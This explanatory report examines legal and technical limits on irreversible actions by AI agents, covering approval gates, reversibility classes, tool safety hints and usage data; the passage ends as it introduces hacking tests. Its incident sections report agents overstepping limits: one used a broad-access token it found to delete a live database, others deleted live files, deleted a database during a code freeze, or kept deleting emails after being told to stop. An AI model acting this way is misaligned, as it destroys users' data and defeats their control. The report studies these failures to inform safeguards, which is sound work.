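# Legal limits on irreversible actions by AI agents: why they are few and what has been proposed

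## What does limiting an AI agent's actions mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal with limited human involvement. Organisations use agents to write software, sort email, answer customers and process invoices. While doing this work, an agent may delete data, send messages, move money or change a system that people depend on. Many of these actions are easy to undo, but some are irreversible, meaning that the people responsible cannot restore the earlier state. Many people therefore want a human to consent before an agent takes an irreversible action. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule requiring this consent.

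There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, reserves the word for systems that can independently pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. A chatbot that can look up the weather is an agent under the first definition but probably not under the second. The disagreement matters less for a rule about actions, since looking up the weather would fall outside the rule anyway. Distinguishing agents from ordinary automation is harder. A script that deletes old log files every night also acts without anyone watching, but a programmer decided in advance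 what it would delete. An agent's language model selects actions during the task, and may select one that nobody foresaw.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an AI assistant to pay the invoice that came from the printing company this morning. The assistant consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which programmers often call a harness. Its developers gave it tools for searching the mailbox, opening an attachment and sending a payment. For each tool, they wrote a description and a list of inputs. The model receives these descriptions but not the tools' code.

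The software sends the bookkeeper's instruction to the model together with the tool descriptions. The model responds with a short structured request that names the mailbox tool and gives the words to search for. This is a tool call, meaning one request by an agent for other software to do something, such as read a file or send a payment. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit.

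Two rounds later the conversation contains the text of the invoice, and the model's next call specifies the payment tool, a payee, an account number and a sum of €1,840. A carefully built system checks permissions before it runs such a call. *Tool/function calling*, part of the documentation for the open-source web publishing system TYPO3, describes one way to do this. A gate admits or denies each call, and if the tool is marked as writing data, the run halts until someone approves. In our example, the bookkeeper sees the payee and the sum and clicks "yes". The software then uses the firm's credentials to send an instruction to the bank. The bank checks the credentials and the account's limits, then moves the money. This is the first step that changes anything outside the conversation. The bank's confirmation goes back to the model, which reports that the invoice is paid.

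A gate like this depends on accurate labels. If a tool's author forgets to declare that it writes data, its calls go through without a pause. Labels are less informative for tools that can do many things, such as the interfaces Anthropic publishes for running shell commands and for controlling a desktop or browser. A shell tool can list a folder's contents or erase the folder, and the two calls differ only in the text of the command, so a check of the tool's name alone cannot distinguish them. The gate also has to be on the system that runs the call. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation is usually over by the time the customer's software receives a record of the call.

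### Four places for a limit

A limit can apply at four points along this path: the model's training, the software around the model, the service that receives the call, and the law that binds the people and companies involved.

Training affects which tool calls a model tends to propose. A developer can train a model to refuse certain actions, or to stop and ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and its programming agent, Claude Code, asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11% of the cases where Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A limit set by training carries over to every product that uses the model, including those whose makers gave no thought to safety, but it only makes the model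 less likely to take an unwanted action and can't guarantee that it won't.

Ordinary software can offer something closer to a guarantee. If the bookkeeper's assistant has no payment tool and no other route to the bank, nothing the model produces will send a payment. If it does have a payment tool, the software can hold every call to that tool. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but many users turn this requirement off. An agent with a shell tool may also use a password left in a file to reach a service by a route nobody accounted for.

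The service that receives an agent's instructions can also limit what the agent does. A bank may be unable to tell whether a bookkeeper or an agent sent an instruction with valid credentials, but it can still cap the day's payments, ask for a second confirmation on the account holder's phone, or hold a transfer for an hour. A company that hosts databases can keep deleted data for some days before erasing it. Such delays create an undo window, a period after an action during which someone can still cancel it or restore what was there. This kind of protection is relevant to cases like that of PocketOS, a software firm whose live database a coding agent deleted. A limit at the service applies to agents from every developer, but it also slows down human customers and protects only what that service holds.

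Unlike the other three, law binds people and organisations and has no direct effect on software. A legislature that wants an agent to wait for consent has to put a duty on someone who can make it wait. Three roles recur in AI law. The developer makes the model, the provider sells the system built on it, and the deployer uses that system. In the example, these are an AI laboratory, the company that sells the bookkeeping assistant, and the bookkeeper's employer. (The EU AI Act also uses "provider" for the company that offers a general-purpose model, which here is the developer.) The bank has none of these roles in the transaction, so a law that applied only to them would leave out the party best placed to hold the money back, although banking law may well cover the bank.

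Choosing among developers, providers and deployers is hard because none of them has all the relevant information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps that already exist between these groups. Anthropic, for example, says it has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one agent session. It also says that when Claude orders a financial trade for a customer, it cannot tell whether the trade is actually executed or only simulated. A duty on the developer to prevent irreversible actions would therefore require it to judge tool calls whose effects it often cannot observe. The deployer knows far more about the effects but usually much less about how the model behaves.

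### Approval, monitoring and the force of a rule

Human approval means that a person explicitly consents to an action before the agent carries it out. Under human monitoring, a person watches the agent and can step in, but does not approve each action. If the person does nothing, the agent makes the payment to the printing company under monitoring but not under approval. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both arrangements, so the phrase alone doesn't make clear whether the agent needs consent to act.

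In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user is an approver at the fourth level and an observer at the fifth. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can build a product at either level with the same model in the same environment. If that is right, a legislature could require approval for certain actions without restricting how capable models become.

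As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to stop approving each action and monitor the agent instead. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that at least some of the people who stopped approving actions were still watching. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight depends on whether a person is in a position to intervene. It opposes any legal requirement to approve every action because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

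Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion. Its argument is reasonable for programming, where, as the company points out, people can test and review the output before releasing it. The argument is much weaker for a payment or deletion that finishes before an observer can stop it. It is also directed at a rule that covers every action. Requiring approval for a short list of actions and monitoring the rest would produce far fewer requests, and Anthropic's figures are not enough to tell whether people would read them.

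Limits on an AI agent's actions can be legally binding or voluntary. Binding law is a statute, regulation or treaty that a court or authority can enforce. Voluntary guidance includes standards, frameworks and commitments that carry no legal penalty of their own. Claude Code's approval default, for example, is a company's own choice, and the company could drop it at any time. Some instruments fall in between. The EU AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, meaning models fit for many different uses, and a voluntary code of practice gives those companies detailed guidance on how to comply. A company can legally decline to follow the code, but it must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

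### Rules about actions, models and decisions

The EU AI Act is a useful contrast because most of it regulates models and systems rather than their actions. Its rules for general-purpose models concern what a developer builds and offers. For the models that present the most serious risks, the developer has to identify and reduce those risks without knowing every tool that a customer will later connect. The Act's heaviest duties for finished systems apply to those it calls high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. Many of the listed uses end in a decision about a person, such as who gets a loan or a school place.

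The bookkeeper's assistant can do damage without triggering much of either set of rules. Suppose the invoice was forged and the €1,840 went to a thief. The model may have passed every test a regulator required, and the payment was not a decision about anyone's loan or schooling. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A rule about actions would apply to the payment itself. It might bar any agent from sending more than a given sum to a new payee without a person's consent, regardless of the model it runs on or the firm's line of business.

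Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real case of the same type, with trivial stakes, in which Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* as an experiment. The system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A rule about building models, or one about decisions on people, would probably not have prevented the fish order. Requiring a person to approve unusual orders and gifts would have caught both the fish and the console, provided that the person was paying attention.

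Rules about actions can be harder to apply than rules about models. A regulator can examine a model before its release, and only a few companies make the most capable ones. Agents make millions of tool calls, and somebody has to decide in advance which ones need consent. The answer depends on context, since deleting a file is irreversible only if no copy exists. Rules about actions can also overlap with rules about decisions. An agent that emails a loan refusal to an applicant both takes an action and delivers a decision about a person, and a legislature could regulate it on either ground.

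Agents are now capable and common enough for the choice to matter in practice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the best public models succeed about half the time on largely software tasks that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), however, reports that unaided agents had a success rate of only 46% on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A November 2026 study of large US companies by the trade publisher PYMNTS found that 89% used agents but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.

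Companies already decide for themselves what their agents may do. The open question is whether the law should forbid agents to take some actions without a person's consent, and if so, which ones.

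## Which actions count as irreversible?

Whether people can restore the earlier state is hard to judge when an action has several effects and some are easier to undo than others. If an agent sends a customer the wrong price list, the firm can send a correction, but it can't make the customer forget the prices.

### Seven kinds of action

Policy and technical writers often start with the kind of action. Seven kinds recur: destroying data, disclosing information, moving money, making legal commitments, changing access rights, operating physical systems and using force.

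If an agent deletes a firm's customer database and the firm has a backup from the night before, it can restore most of the records. Orders that came in since then are lost unless someone can reconstruct them from emails and bank statements. Backups don't help with disclosure. If an agent emails a salary list to a client, the firm can do little more than ask the client to delete the file. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 12 specialists on the effects of actions that an agent might take on a phone. Based on the discussions, they added a category for effects on other people, who may receive sensitive information that they cannot "unsee".

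Money is easier to return if the recipient still has it and is willing to cooperate. A supplier who receives a payment by mistake can send it back. If the payee is a thief who has emptied the account, a bank or insurer may cover the firm's loss, but the thief keeps the money. Undoing a legal commitment also tends to cost money. A firm whose agent accepts a three-year software contract may be able to cancel for a fee or dispute the agent's authority to sign, but until it does, the seller has a claim against it.

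Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. If an agent gives an outside contractor administrator rights, a colleague can revoke them in seconds, but the contractor keeps anything copied in the meantime. If an agent turns off the heating in a greenhouse on a freezing night, it can turn the heating back on in the morning, but the plants will already be dead. The use of force is the extreme case. After an armed drone fires on a house, a government can rebuild the house and compensate the family, but it cannot bring back anyone who died.

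If a legislature listed these seven categories in a law, most of them would also cover trivial actions. For example, turning on a smart light counts as operating a physical system. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to classify individual tool calls by what people can recover afterwards.

### Five classes of recovery

One detailed attempt, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), proposes five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested policy for the agent. It is a preprint dated 17 November from Two Much Labs, a small private laboratory in Singapore.

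| Class | When a call belongs in it | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act autonomously |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state also belong here | Ask each time |
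| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

A call's worst effect determines its class, and a call the classifier does not recognise goes into R4. The policy for R4 still allows a person to authorise the action. The classes describe what a tool does when it works correctly, so they do not cover a payment tool that sends money twice because of a bug.

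Exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acted must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of who changed what may meet the first requirement, but it does not meet the second.

A private file edit meets all three requirements for R1 if the software saves a copy first, the agent can overwrite the file, and no outsider has read the new version. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when the software could not save a copy, the edit became R4 and the software withheld it. They also simulated a colleague who changed a different paragraph after the agent's edit. In all four versions of this test, restoring the saved file removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the changes kept the colleague's work, but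 if both had edited the same line, the merging procedure left the file as it was.

Deleting a database table could belong to several classes. It is R1 if the agent can reload a complete, current backup and no outsider has noticed or acted on the gap. It is R3 if only the hosting company's staff can reload the backup, because the firm then depends on someone else. It is R4 if there is no backup and no other way to rebuild the data. Many databases have a "rollback" command, but it cancels only unfinished changes. The tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested for changing records made each change permanent before reporting back to the agent, so the agent could not roll it back.

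A payment that the recipient will refund normally belongs in R2. The customer gets the money back, perhaps a few days late, and the firm may lose a fee. Waghmare and Sufi stress that a refund function is not enough, because the remaining consequences must also be bounded. If a mistaken charge of €60 caused a customer's rent payment to fail, returning the €60 would not undo that failure.

A public post is R4 because deleting it does not remove what readers have learned. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders the same way, but they are more lenient about incidental notifications. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar software emails the guests, the action's class depends on whether the agent can restore the calendar entry. This convention is questionable because the guests have learned the new time, just as they would have if the agent had written to them.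 Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

Other researchers classify some of the same actions differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. They study whether an agent can still give its user an acceptable result after the user's instructions change, and a correction may be enough for that. Waghmare and Sufi also consider what outsiders now know. In the salary example, a correction might satisfy the firm but would not help the employees whose pay the client has seen. A law meant to protect third parties would need Waghmare and Sufi's stricter view.

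*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before a call runs, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. A step that restores the earlier state exactly can score up to 1. A step that only compensates scores lower because some effects remain, so one with an expected loss of 30% scores at most 0.7. External side effects score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses any call that scores below 0.8. A person chose the losses and the threshold, so the scores are less precise than they look.

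### Safety hints in the Model Context Protocol

Tool developers are the obvious candidates to assign the classes, and many already provide some of the information. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets them attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. These indicate whether the tool is read-only, meaning that it does not modify its environment, whether it may make destructive changes rather than only add things, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool may interact with outside parties. If the developer omits the hints, the tool is treated cautiously by default, as one that may modify its environment, make destructive changes and interact with outside parties.

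None of the hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action, and "destructive" is a poor substitute. Deleting a file that has a backup is destructive, but the file can be restored. Publishing a post only adds something, so the tool's author could truthfully mark it as non-destructive, even though it belongs in R4.

The hints may also be false. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, a server, the program that offers the tools, can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Under the protocol, the agent's software must therefore never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. But most such software, according to the post, treats the user's choice to install a server as a sign of trust. Many servers provide no hints. The post recommends using hints to decide when to show a warning or ask for confirmation, and using firmer controls,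 such as a sandbox that restricts what a program can reach, where a guarantee is needed.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own classes. With AI assistance, they drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 servers. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 (21%) in R4, the top class. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4. Each tool counts once in these figures, though agents may use some tools thousands of times more often than others.

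Comparable hints could be found for 481 of the tools and were translated into classes by a fixed rule. For example, a read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outside became R4. The result differed from the draft label for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 of them and a more lenient one for 33. Ten tools labeled R4 had hints that translated into R0, so software that relied on those hints would have treated them as harmless. No combination of hints could produce R2, because the hints contain no information about compensation. If agents had to ask a person before any call in R2 or above, replacing the draft labels with the hints would change the outcome for 61 tools. The draft labels may be wrong too, so these figures measure disagreement between the labels and the hints, not the hints' error rate.

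### Would people apply a legal definition consistently?

A legal definition is of limited use if two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. The preprint comes closest to testing this in a review of 150 tools by Sufi, one of its two authors. Sufi's ratings matched the draft label for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. Sufi left the other two unrated for lack of evidence.

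Agreement was much higher at the ends of the scale. Sufi matched 58 of the 68 draft labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. R1 and R2 tools are rare, but the sample included every one, so they were overrepresented and the overall result overstates disagreement across all 536 tools in the registry.

A law might only need to separate irreversible actions from all others. On that distinction, Sufi and the draft classified 109 of the 148 tools the same way. Sufi classified 35 of the other 39 as irreversible, while the draft did not. A company that wanted fewer interruptions would therefore have a reason to prefer the draft.

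These numbers don't measure how often independent people would agree. An AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, and Sufi approved them in batches. The draft labels also came from an AI-assisted process, so the study compares two sets of AI-assisted judgments without a correct answer to check them against. Waghmare and Sufi originally proposed an experiment with three people but have not carried it out.

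The review is more useful for locating the disputes. Some came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change, and others concerned who could perform the recovery or whether to account for a possible failure. A statute or a regulator's guidance could answer each of these questions, which would probably remove some of the disagreement. Courts often apply vaguer standards, such as reasonable care, but they do so after the event, with evidence from both sides. An agent's software has to classify a call before running it, so most of the interpretation has to happen in advance.

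Software can apply the resulting rules consistently. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 of their rule checks. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks could not reveal a mistaken rule.

### Leaving unclear cases to a second model

Microsoft researchers have tried a simpler scheme in Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The software asks the user before taking an action marked "always", such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with one marked "never", such as scrolling a page. Clicking a button is marked "maybe", since the button might open a menu or place an order. For these actions, a second language model reads the proposed action and the task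 history, then decides whether the user has to approve.

The second model's instructions require approval for any action that is irreversible or "potentially harmful or impactful", and whenever the model is unsure. The examples that need approval include sending an email and making a purchase, while those that don't include entering an ordinary search query. Creating files appears in both groups. Creating files that the user has not approved needs consent, but creating files in general does not, so the model has to work out which applies.

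For these instructions, Mozannar and colleagues drew on the work of Zhang and colleagues, who had tested how well language models judge the effects of actions on a phone. The models overestimated impact and could not reliably classify its subtler kinds. Current models are probably better at this than those of 2024, but a lawmaker would still have to decide whether a model's judgment is enough to satisfy a legal duty. A regulator can inspect a fixed list before anything goes wrong, which is much harder to do with a model's future decisions. But a fixed list can't distinguish one click from another.

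### Irreversible does not mean serious

Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much harm it does. An agent can't take back a birthday greeting it has sent to a client, but that doesn't call for a law. A reversible action can also do serious harm. If an agent switches off a hospital's patient records for an hour, staff can restore the system completely, but a patient may have received the wrong drug in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi recognise this problem and present their classes as a way to supplement judgments of severity, not replace them.

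The number of people affected matters too. The software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that updating one customer's preferences and notifying 50,000 users do not belong in the same approval tier, even though both may be technically reversible. (Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the notification would be R4 if the users were outsiders.) The blog also argues that medical records, financial transactions and contracts need a responsible person at the moment of action, even if the change is easy to undo.

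Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend rating each action separately for reversibility and impact. In their design, software blocks dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. They warn that coarse ratings will block safe actions and that very fine ratings are a burden to maintain.

A law that required consent for every irreversible action would cover every email an agent sends to an outsider. A legislature could narrow the law with a severity threshold, such as a sum of money or a number of people affected. A law based on severity alone would treat a large payment that the bank can still cancel the same as one that has already settled. The law should still consider reversibility because it determines whether people can correct a mistake they notice afterwards.

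A user may also want an action that cannot be undone. Kang and colleagues tested their system on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Refusing calls with a low score improved average task performance in only eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. In retail it often made agents worse, and the average task score of one model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Kang and colleagues caution that these task scores do not measure prevented harm. Still, a customer who asks to change an order may want the very action the software refuses. A consent rule avoids some of these unwanted refusals because the customer can approve the action.

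### The same call in different settings

Whether an action is reversible can depend on how much time has passed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of messaging apps that let a sender retract a message for only a short period, such as two minutes. A customer can easily cancel an order right after placing it, but cancelling is harder once the seller has shipped the goods. Even a successful reversal may leave traces, such as a confirmation email.

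Small technical differences can also determine whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the browser tab and then reopened it. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox brought back text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text from a richer editor. A legal list that classified closing a browser tab as either reversible or irreversible would be wrong in some of these cases.

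A firm can therefore change the class of an agent's action without changing the agent, by keeping backups or adding an undo window. For example, a mail service that holds outgoing messages for 30 seconds lets the sender cancel before anyone has read them. The sender cannot undo the disclosure after delivery, so Waghmare and Sufi do not allow a firm to lower the class of a disclosure. Zhai and colleagues argue that redesigning tools and workflows is the only way to reduce these unavoidable losses, since even a much better model cannot reverse a payment that has settled.

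Because reversibility depends on the setting, a statute that exempted actions a firm can fully reverse could give firms a reason to keep backups and build undo windows. But firms would be classifying their own actions, and an untested backup may not work. The statute would have to specify who must prove that recovery is possible, and when. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a firm that relies on a saved copy must confirm the copy before the call runs and refer to it in the audit record. An auditor could check that more easily than a general assurance that backups exist, although the classifier cannot verify that the copy is complete.

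An action's classification also depends on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but an agent that has just read a password can disclose it by including it in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi's software can account for this by tracking the whole session. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send information out rises to R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. A law that classified each call separately would treat reading the password and fetching the page as two harmless actions.

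## How often do agents take irreversible actions, and what has gone wrong?

The most direct evidence on frequency comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface, through which other firms' software uses Claude. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way.

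### What the 0.8% measures

Firms presumably wanted to send most of those emails, so the figure is not an error rate. The share of tasks that include an irreversible step must be higher, because one task can take many calls. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call. In practice, these calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, where an agent sends messages all day. An agent that edits code on a laptop may rarely do anything irreversible. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls, and Anthropic notes that its method gives extra weight to work with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. The rate for a sales or bookkeeping agent could therefore be much higher.

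Claude assigned the labels. Privacy restrictions prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. They could not link calls into sessions, so they analysed each call separately. Whether a deletion can be undone may also depend on a backup that isn't mentioned in the conversation. The sample mixes real use with tests, so errors in the other direction are likely too. Several of the riskiest groups of calls look like security evaluations, in which nothing real was at stake. The data also come from one company and cover only a few months around the start of 2026.

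The figures on human involvement are probably too high, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Apparent involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. All these percentages describe the whole sample, so they don't show how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls had a person's consent, which is what a legislature would most want to know.

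### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. Many of these changes, such as file edits, are easy to undo, but the category also includes sending emails and steering drones. Agents have more opportunities to do something irreversible than they did two years ago, and Anthropic's 0.8% figure may already be out of date.

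The best evidence on harm in ordinary use comes from programming. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of these, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, involved damage that was hard to reverse.

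In most of those 11 episodes, the agent went beyond what the developer had authorised. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 episodes affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases.

The count of 11 is uncertain. When human experts labelled a sample of 100 episodes, the language model agreed with them on the severity of only 64%. If the model wrongly put one in 500 of the other episodes in a milder category, the true number would be about four times as high. The developers also chose to share their logs, so the data largely leave out private company projects, where an agent is more likely to have access to a live customer database. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe. In 91% of the cases where the log shows a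 fix, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

Agents overstep more often in tests designed to catch overstepping. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks, depending on the agent. People can usually restore a modified file, so this is evidence that agents go beyond their assigned task, but only weak evidence about permanent loss.

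Collections of incidents can't supply the missing rate. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, assembled 487 public records of agent failures and security weaknesses. In 336 of these, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved real harm rather than a demonstration that harm was possible. That share depends heavily on who publishes, and rises to 40% if the ten largest sources are left out. The registry also has no count of the agents that ran without incident. The same problem affects *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. Such collections are more useful for finding out how things go wrong.

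### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for the company in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it itself.

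The agent found a token, which works like a password for software, stored elsewhere on the machine. PocketOS had meant the token for a limited purpose, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to send Railway a single instruction to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Railway's programming interface checked the token and immediately deleted the volume and its attached backups, without asking anyone to confirm.

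Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and said it took nine seconds. The "confession" was the agent's response when asked to explain itself. It listed the safety rules it had broken and, according to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* (2026), said it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an earlier action even when that explanation is wrong.

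Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old backup and had a 30-hour outage. Rental firms were missing recent bookings and customer records, which people had to reconstruct by hand.

Railway gave its own account in Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirmed that the agent used a token with the widest possible access and that the interface deleted the volume immediately, but said that it had recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters such as a fire at a data centre.

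Crane confirmed that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, finding out, and Cooper gave ABC News the same figure, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. Crane's confirmation carries some weight because he had just publicly blamed Railway. He is also the main source for the events before the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

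Several published accounts nevertheless describe a permanent loss. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and The Indian Express mentions significant gaps. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also records "significant data loss". These accounts most likely rely on what Crane knew before Railway found the backups. Anyone who uses such a monitor to count irreversible losses will wrongly include this one.

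The date is also uncertain. Good Morning America's report implies that the agent deleted the data on Saturday 25 April and that Crane announced the recovery the next day. Computing reports that Railway recovered the data after two days, which would put the deletion on Friday. Tom's Hardware dates Crane's announcement to Monday 27 April.

Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its programming interface, which agents and other software use, did not. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. If the agent made the same call today, PocketOS could cancel the deletion without Railway's help.

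Crane argued for a stricter rule, under which destructive operations would require confirmation that "cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as a text message or typing the volume's name. This would have stopped the call before it did any damage, whereas an undo window would still have left the rental firms without their records until someone cancelled the deletion. But requiring confirmation would also halt the ordinary scripts that firms use to delete volumes automatically. Railway's delay lets those scripts run and protects customers who notice a mistake within two days.

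Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion was hard to recover from but not irreversible, because staff at the hosting company, Railway, restored the records of Crane's company from copies that neither he nor the agent could reach. During the outage, Crane had no way of knowing that the data could be recovered.

### Losses without a usable backup

Other victims had no such copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer's September 2026 Reddit post about using Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last job involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other locations, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the test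 folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete.

This took less than two minutes. The agent also destroyed the project's Git history, which developers use to restore earlier versions, and there was no copy on another machine. Recovery software might have saved some of the files. The only source for this account is a Reddit post that is no longer available.

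An approval step might not have helped. The developer had asked the agent to rebuild the test folder, so a request to clear out the old one would have looked reasonable. To refuse it, the developer would have needed to know that the folder contained links to live files and that the deletion would follow them.

A month later, Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The agent had access to a production server and erased the finished season, which represented months of work. The backup also failed, so the programme needed a new edit. The new edit may be as good as the first, but it means repeating those months of work and missing the release date. The account is uncertain, as "reportedly" in the headline indicates.

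Instructions also failed in an earlier case. Kumar and colleagues cite a July 2025 report that a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

Human monitoring can fail too. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a Russian-language report on the deleted files, also describes what happened to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, in February 2026. Yue had tried an assistant called OpenClaw on a test email account, where it worked correctly. When she connected it to her main account, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued while she watched and told it to stop. Her commands were only messages to the agent. A stop button that cut off its access to the mailbox would have worked whatever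 the model did next.

### Tests that affected real organisations

In two cases from July 2026, agents being tested for hacking ability acted against outsiders without approval from anyone at the organisations running the tests.

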